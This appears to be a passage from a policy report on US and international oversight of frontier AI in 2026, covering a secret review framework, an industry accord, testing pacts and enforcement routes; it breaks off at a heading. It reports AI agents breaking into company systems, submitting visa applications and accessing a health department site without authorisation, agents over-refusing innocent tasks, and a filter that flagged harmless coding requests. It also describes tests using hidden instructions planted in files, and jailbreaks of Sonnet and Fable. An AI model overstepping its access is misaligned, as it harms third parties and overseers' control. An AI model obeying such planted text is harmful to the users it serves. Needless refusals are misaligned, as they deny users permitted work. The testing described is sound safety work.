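Later in July, officials apparently gained a say over existing partner lists as well. Anthropic had been choosing who could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that, according to CNBC's sources, both lists now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. If the sources were right, officials could now veto a partner as part of what it meant to "collaborate".

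Early access to a leading model can bring commercial or political advantages as well as better defences. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner imagined an administration secretly giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart. Conner had no evidence of anything like this, and the centre is a left-leaning opponent of the administration. But without public criteria for choosing partners, outsiders would have trouble telling a biased choice from a reasonable one.

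### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was ready but gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

The administration briefed developers at the White House on 4 August. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. One source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework. Meta had been the only major US developer outside federal review in June, so its agreement closed the most obvious gap.

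Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people familiar with the briefing. It reportedly applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A model is closed-source if its developer keeps its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, private. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". "National-security risk" is also broader than the order's cyber threshold, so either the reviewers look at more than hacking or the people describing the framework simplified it.

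A mix of administration officials runs the review instead of a single agency. This could bring in more expertise, but it leaves developers with no single office to deal with and Congress with no single official to question.

The rules for handling models seem strict. During the review, a submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan also quoted an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the framework would restrict internal use of unreleased models, which the institutes' agreements mostly leave alone, and would be expensive for companies that use their newest models in their own research. But the word could refer to government employees, which would make the limit an ordinary precaution against leaks, and only the framework's text could settle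 which reading is right.

The administration does not plan to publish the voluntary review framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework the rulebook for ensuring that companies don't endanger the public, and argued that it can't work if only the companies know what is in it.

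Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to Britain because the administration had for a time asked developers not to give UK AISI new models before release. It is also unclear which models, if any, have gone through the procedure and whether officials have changed it since August.

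The order classifies the benchmark, and that secrecy is easy to justify. If the benchmark were public, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers could see which skills worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to the definitions, the timetable or the criteria for choosing partners.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. This could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. But Nolan found that some developers of open-weight models think the exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". These developers were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

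Smaller labs complain that a few dominant firms talk to officials in private and that the resulting rules may shape the market for everyone else. Stan reported that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

The complaint is only partly convincing. Large developers carry most of the burden, including any delay before launch, and a small company whose models are far below the threshold loses nothing directly. But OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from knowing the rules, because they can plan a launch around what officials told them, while a company approaching the frontier for the first time has to guess. Government review could also become a selling point with banks and hospitals, even if the government never meant it as an endorsement.

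The exclusion is harder to defend on security grounds. The open-weight models that most worry Washington come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway. But American open-weight developers might volunteer, and reviewing their models before release is especially valuable because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after launch but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

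### Whether the framework is a licence in all but name

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since June that the arrangement isn't really voluntary. When Trump signed the order, Thierer complained of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that open-ended orders help officials extend their control from security to other matters, including content. In August, he called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

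Conner reached much the same conclusion from the opposite side of politics. In Conner's view, the export controls on Anthropic, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the later "green light" together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so a request from officials carried an implicit threat.

Developers may decline review, and the order does not make it illegal to release an unreviewed model, so review is not a licence in the legal sense. The Congressional Research Service treated this freedom as a weakness, because the government's coverage would have gaps if major developers stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Thierer and Sanders both criticised the order, but they disagreed about whether a company can refuse in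 practice.

Events in the summer of 2026 mostly support Thierer. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI delayed a launch at officials' request. Meta held out longer, apparently without penalty, but it too had agreed by August. These events all came before the framework was in use, so they are better evidence of the administration's influence over developers than of how the August rules work. A real test would be a developer releasing a covered model without offering it for review, but no such case is known.

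The largest closed-model developers could legally refuse, but doing so looked risky. Calling the result a licence may be too generous, because licensing laws normally provide published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. A company that holds back a model after a phone call from the White House has none of these, and may have little to challenge in court.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Several bills would go further and establish review in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one, argued that review belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

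### The four layers of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about how companies supervise themselves. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

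The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
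- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar structure, in which separate teams manage risks, check that work and audit it. The Accord applies this structure to training as well as to released products, so it could catch problems that a test just before launch would miss. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, involved an unreleased model.

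Bank regulators can demand to see what a bank's auditors find, but the Accord has no equivalent. Audit findings go to the company's own directors. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and its reported terms include no penalty for a company that skips a layer, no government body to check compliance and no duty to publish an audit. It also had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

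The wording on auditors is also loose. An "auditor or evaluator" could be an accounting firm, a security consultancy or a non-profit such as METR, and these would do very different work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai has a commercial interest in strict requirements because she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments.

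Participants disagreed about the Accord's purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with Amodei's view, since the signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

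### Putting the Accord into practice

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

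They had no new rules to back up the warning. The task force did not discuss any new laws or regulations at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

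Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who chairs the task force, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was assigned to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to their first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

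| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

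The deadlines are still voluntary, but outsiders can check whether a company has announced a roadmap by 31 December. Judging the quality of the audits will be much harder, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing them.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. Its board committee could then meet on the day those standards are due, when it could check little more than whether they exist. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each set a different minimum and still meet the January deadline.

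## Agreements between governments

The Accord holds American companies to promises they made to their own president. Other governments cannot hold the companies to those promises, although their citizens use the same models, so several have made agreements with each other instead. A government can promise another what it controls, such as staff time, test methods and findings, but it cannot promise access to a model.

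### Two memoranda, two years apart

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the two countries' institutes "intend to" do. Britain and Australia signed theirs in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The UK government described it in a press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and Australia published a short overview.

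The British and American institutes planned to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to contracts and national law. If UK AISI has promised a developer to keep a test result confidential, it can't pass the result to CAISI without the developer's permission, so companies partly decide what the two governments can tell each other. Under the narrower Australian pact, the institutes will share research findings and what they know about emerging capabilities, including how attackers could use them. Neither pair of governments has announced a deadline for warning each other about a dangerous result.

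The 2024 plans for common test methods were more ambitious because the shared approach would also cover infrastructure and procedures. The planned joint test was the only item on the list that an outsider could count. Britain and Australia aim to develop best practice together but did not announce a joint test. They also agreed to support an international network of institutes, which was formed after April 2024 and has taken on much of this work.

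Both pacts include joint research. Britain and the United States wanted it partly to align their AI safety policies, while Britain and Australia were more interested in ways to measure and manage risks. Staff exchanges are the weakest item in both pacts, and neither requires them. In 2024 the institutes intended to "explore" them. In 2026 the British government wrote that the new pact would "open the door" to them, and the Australian Government left them out of its list of aims.

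### Other current pacts

Britain is a party to at least four of the five other pacts below.

| Date | Parties | Content | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Britain and the United States | Technology Prosperity Deal, with one bullet point on the partnership between the institutes | Disclaims legal obligation |
| 13 October 2026 | Britain and Canada | Security standards, information sharing, exchanges on capabilities and test methods | Announced partnership, no legal terms given |
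| 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Paris Declaration on evaluating frontier models and reporting incidents | Diplomatic statement |
| 12 November 2026 | Britain and Norway | Six areas of AI cooperation, one of them testing and security | Disclaims rights and obligations |
| November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains | Declaration, no immediate trade restrictions |

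The Canadian partnership has the most practical content. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so its members have long experience of handling each other's secrets. But Britain and Canada are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, more than two years after they announced a partnership in May 2024.

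Testing is a small part of the broader technology agreements. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers subjects from computing infrastructure and defence to quantum technology, and one of its six items is cooperation between UK AISI and its partner, AI Norway. Pax Silica has a different focus, and its five working groups will coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

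### When an agreement is a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A memorandum can therefore be a treaty. The test for any text is whether the parties intended to take on legal obligations.

Lawyers look mainly at the wording of an agreement to tell whether governments intended it to be legally binding. Treaty drafters usually write that the "parties" "shall" do something and that the text "enters into force". In a non-binding text, British drafters write that the "participants" "will" do something and that the text "comes into effect". Registration is another clue, because a government that registers a text presumably thinks it is binding. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, and a state can't invoke an unregistered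 treaty before the International Court of Justice.

Neither clue is conclusive. In 1994 the court ruled that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one, but the court relied on what the minutes contained. It also held that an unregistered treaty is still valid.

The statement between Britain and Norway is clearly not a treaty, though it looks a little like one because ministers signed it for their governments, in two copies. The word "shall" never appears, the signatories are called "Participants", and they "committed" only to exploring collaboration in "potential areas". Near the end, the two governments also deny creating any rights or obligations under international or domestic law, so there is no treaty to register.

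The phrase "intend to" in the British summary of the memorandum with the United States also suggests that the memorandum is not binding, although a summary is weaker evidence than the signed document. The UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) records that the minister who signed the memorandum told Parliament about it 15 days later.

Governments have good reasons to choose this form. They can sign quickly, without ratification, and revise their plans as models and tests change.

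### The British and American tests of 2024

The two institutes went further than they had planned in their memorandum when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The tests were only loosely joint. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran separate but complementary tests. They helped each other with methods and interpretation, and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch.

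The tests of Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff first ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks to find faults in the set-up that might hold the model back. They fixed these, ran the full tests, and compared the results with those of three existing models.

They repeated much of this with OpenAI's o1 in December, without the safeguard tests. The hacking results show what a second tester adds:

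| Model and test | Institute | New model | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 public tasks | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "apprentice" tasks | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| o1, 40 public tasks | CAISI | 45% | 35% |
| o1, "apprentice" tasks | UK AISI | 46% | 46% |
| o1, "technical non-expert" tasks | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |

CAISI found that Sonnet performed slightly worse than the best comparison model, while UK AISI found that it performed better. For o1, CAISI found a clear improvement and UK AISI found none. The samples were small, and in CAISI's test Sonnet trailed by only one task, solving 13 against 14. A government that saw only one institute's results could easily have drawn too firm a conclusion.

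Sonnet made bigger gains in other areas, scoring 47% on UK AISI's general reasoning tasks, against 35% for the best comparison model. In biology, it did worse than human experts on most of CAISI's questions but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish those results. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards, and UK AISI did so routinely.

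The technical reports, which the institutes published under their old names, include long lists of reservations. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software, but a better-prepared version might have scored higher. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which may have lowered the scores. In both reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe to release.

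### The network's joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it about a year later. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind testing. Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025 (DSIT, 2025).

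The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on standard questions in maths, reading and general knowledge. NIST acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The testers mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together, and they met every week to do so.

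The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that developers test mostly in English also hold in other languages, which no single institute could easily have studied alone. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas tested. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

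The third exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later one when they reviewed the network's work in November 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

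*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand, a test of two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were vague or risky in ways the user hadn't noticed. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could harm a real person.

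On average, the better agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. Not all the failures were harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both harmful behavior and lack of ability. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

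The exercise produced better evidence about the language models used as graders. Testers increasingly use one model to mark another's work because people are slow and expensive. Two models marked every task, and human annotators checked their marks. One model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed the request as harmless.

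The network as a whole has done less joint testing since then, although CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. That month the members met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance document. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If many institutes follow the guidance, one country's results will be easier for another to use.

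A country also gains some say over what others measure when its methods become the shared ones. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and in February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### What partners gain and what they still lack

Expertise is the clearest gain, especially for countries with no frontier developer. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises before it had finished setting up an institute. Partners also provide language skills. Singapore could run a model in Farsi or Kiswahili, but it relied on colleagues elsewhere to judge the answers. It is less clear that agreements reduce duplicated work. CAISI and UK AISI each ran a full set of hacking tests on Sonnet and o1, which gave them a useful check on their results but probably didn't save much labour.

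The gains are also uneven. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan experts were well placed to notice errors in a system they didn't control. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so differences in wealth can't fully explain who ran the models. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

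Access to models is the main thing these agreements can't provide. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they planned further tests "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". If Anthropic had refused, the memorandum between their governments would not have given them access. Australia is in a weaker position still, because its memorandum with Anthropic leaves out unreleased models. Its memorandum with Britain can't provide access to them either, because UK AISI has no right to pass on a model that a developer lent it for testing.

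The developer's home government can also object, as the United States did for a time to UK AISI's early access. In the published summary of the two countries' 2024 memorandum, neither government promised to refrain from interfering with the other's access.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) addresses the problem more directly because developers signed it alongside governments. The nine companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today could continue to do so. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did the United States, whose objection would matter more than any other government's.

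A treaty could deal with this directly, because states that joined would have to make their own developers comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Today's network has no such authority, and could gain it over American models only if the United States agreed to be bound.

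## What can be enforced, and by whom

Without a treaty or a statute on frontier AI, anyone who wants to enforce a developer's commitments has to use laws made for other purposes. If Google DeepMind launched a new Gemini model without first giving UK AISI the "priority technical access" in its memorandum, several people might want to take action, but most of them would struggle to do so.

### Contract and reliance

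DSIT might first try to enforce its agreement with Google DeepMind under contract law. In England, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side, terms clear enough for a court to apply, and an intention to be legally bound. Courts presume that intention in business dealings, but the parties can rule it out, as DSIT and Google DeepMind did. Even without their disclaimer, a judge would have to decide what "priority" means. Because damages are the usual remedy for a breach, the judge would also have to decide how much money DSIT lost when its testers saw a model late, and an institute has no lost profits to claim.

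American courts give less weight to whether the parties intended to be legally bound, but they generally respect a clear statement that a promise has no legal effect. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether they contain such a statement.

A promise can bind even without a contract, because someone relied on it. American courts call this promissory estoppel. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect the other side to act on it, the other side must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. An institute could argue that it hired biologists and reserved computing power for a test that never happened. But it would have to explain why it relied on a document that both sides had labelled non-binding, and a court might award only the wasted costs. English law is stricter and generally allows promissory estoppel only as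 a defence, not as the basis of a claim.

The most enforceable duties in these arrangements are probably those the institute owes the developer. English courts protect confidential information even without a contract if the recipient knew, or should have known, that it was confidential. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime. A developer whose unreleased model leaked from an institute would therefore have a much better case than an institute that never received a model.

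Members of the public are not parties to the agreements, but someone harmed by a model could sue the developer for negligence. A court would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". If so, a developer that skipped government review when its competitors had accepted it would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. But a person can sue for negligence only after being harmed, and a court can't easily judge a company against a US framework that the government keeps secret.

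### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, doesn't need a contract to act against a company. Under its long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

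A private promise to CAISI would rarely meet the deception test, because consumers never see it. Public statements are easier to challenge. If a developer told customers that an institute had tested a model before release when it hadn't, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A missed deadline under the Accord would be harder to pursue, because a company that sincerely announces a plan and later drops it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The case would be stronger if the company kept advertising an audit it had cancelled. The deception test also gives companies a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely.

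The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, came under an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. Seven years passed between the order and the settlement, while few frontier models stay at the frontier for even a year.

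The FTC opened a probe into AI safety in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what was true. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

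On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic was presenting its plan to go public that day, and it told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. No later step is known, and by early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

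The FTC can ask a court to enforce these demands, a power the institutes lack. But its investigators are mostly examining past conduct, and an FTC subpoena is poorly suited to testing a model before launch. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the Accord. That overlap might persuade companies to take their promises under the Accord more seriously, but it could also give the administration a way to pressure a company it dislikes. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny.

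### Government purchasing terms

A government that buys AI can make testing a condition of the sale. If the supplier breaks that condition, the government can cancel the contract or withhold payment, depending on the terms. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss. A safety promise could therefore bind a developer most firmly through a purchase contract, provided that the contract includes it.

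Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and usually only to the products they sell to it. Ropes & Gray noted that California's new certification scheme for AI suppliers applies only to companies that sell to the state. In Britain, a contract for a jobseekers' assistant would be an unsuitable place to require access to an unreleased frontier model.

The Trump administration has used purchasing terms largely to secure its own supply of AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11). The memorandum requires national security agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has an obvious reason to want this,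 but a developer that found a dangerous fault in its model might need permission before it could withdraw or alter the military version.

### State attorneys general

US state attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws without federal action. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The suit alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn Floridians of its dangers and released it without proper safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The case went to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

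On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). His motion cites the break-in at Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

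Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it will probably win the case, would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and the order would serve the public interest. The incidents are good evidence of danger, but Uthmeier is suing under a consumer protection law, and the link between misleading Floridians and training an unreleased model is weak. An order about advertising or children's accounts would fit that law better. No ruling on the request was known by early December.

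Uthmeier also tried to use OpenAI's public promises against it. OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier argued that if Sam Altman "meant what he said about slowing down", he could join Florida's request. OpenAI could end its own pause whenever it liked, but it would need the court's permission to end an injunction.

None of these routes would give UK AISI's testers access to the hypothetical Gemini model before launch. But a government can pressure a developer in other ways, even one that has kept all its agreements.

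### The export-control directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong filters against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

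Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a minor weakness.

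At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

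Anthropic complied but objected that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

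Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. Sacks considered the jailbreak much more serious and described it as making a cyber weapon operable.

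Many of the people who lost access were cyber defenders. On 14 June more than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who repair software. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to pause or fix the model voluntarily.

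After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

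Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" was awkward because Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any preclearance requirement.

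### Whether the directive was lawful

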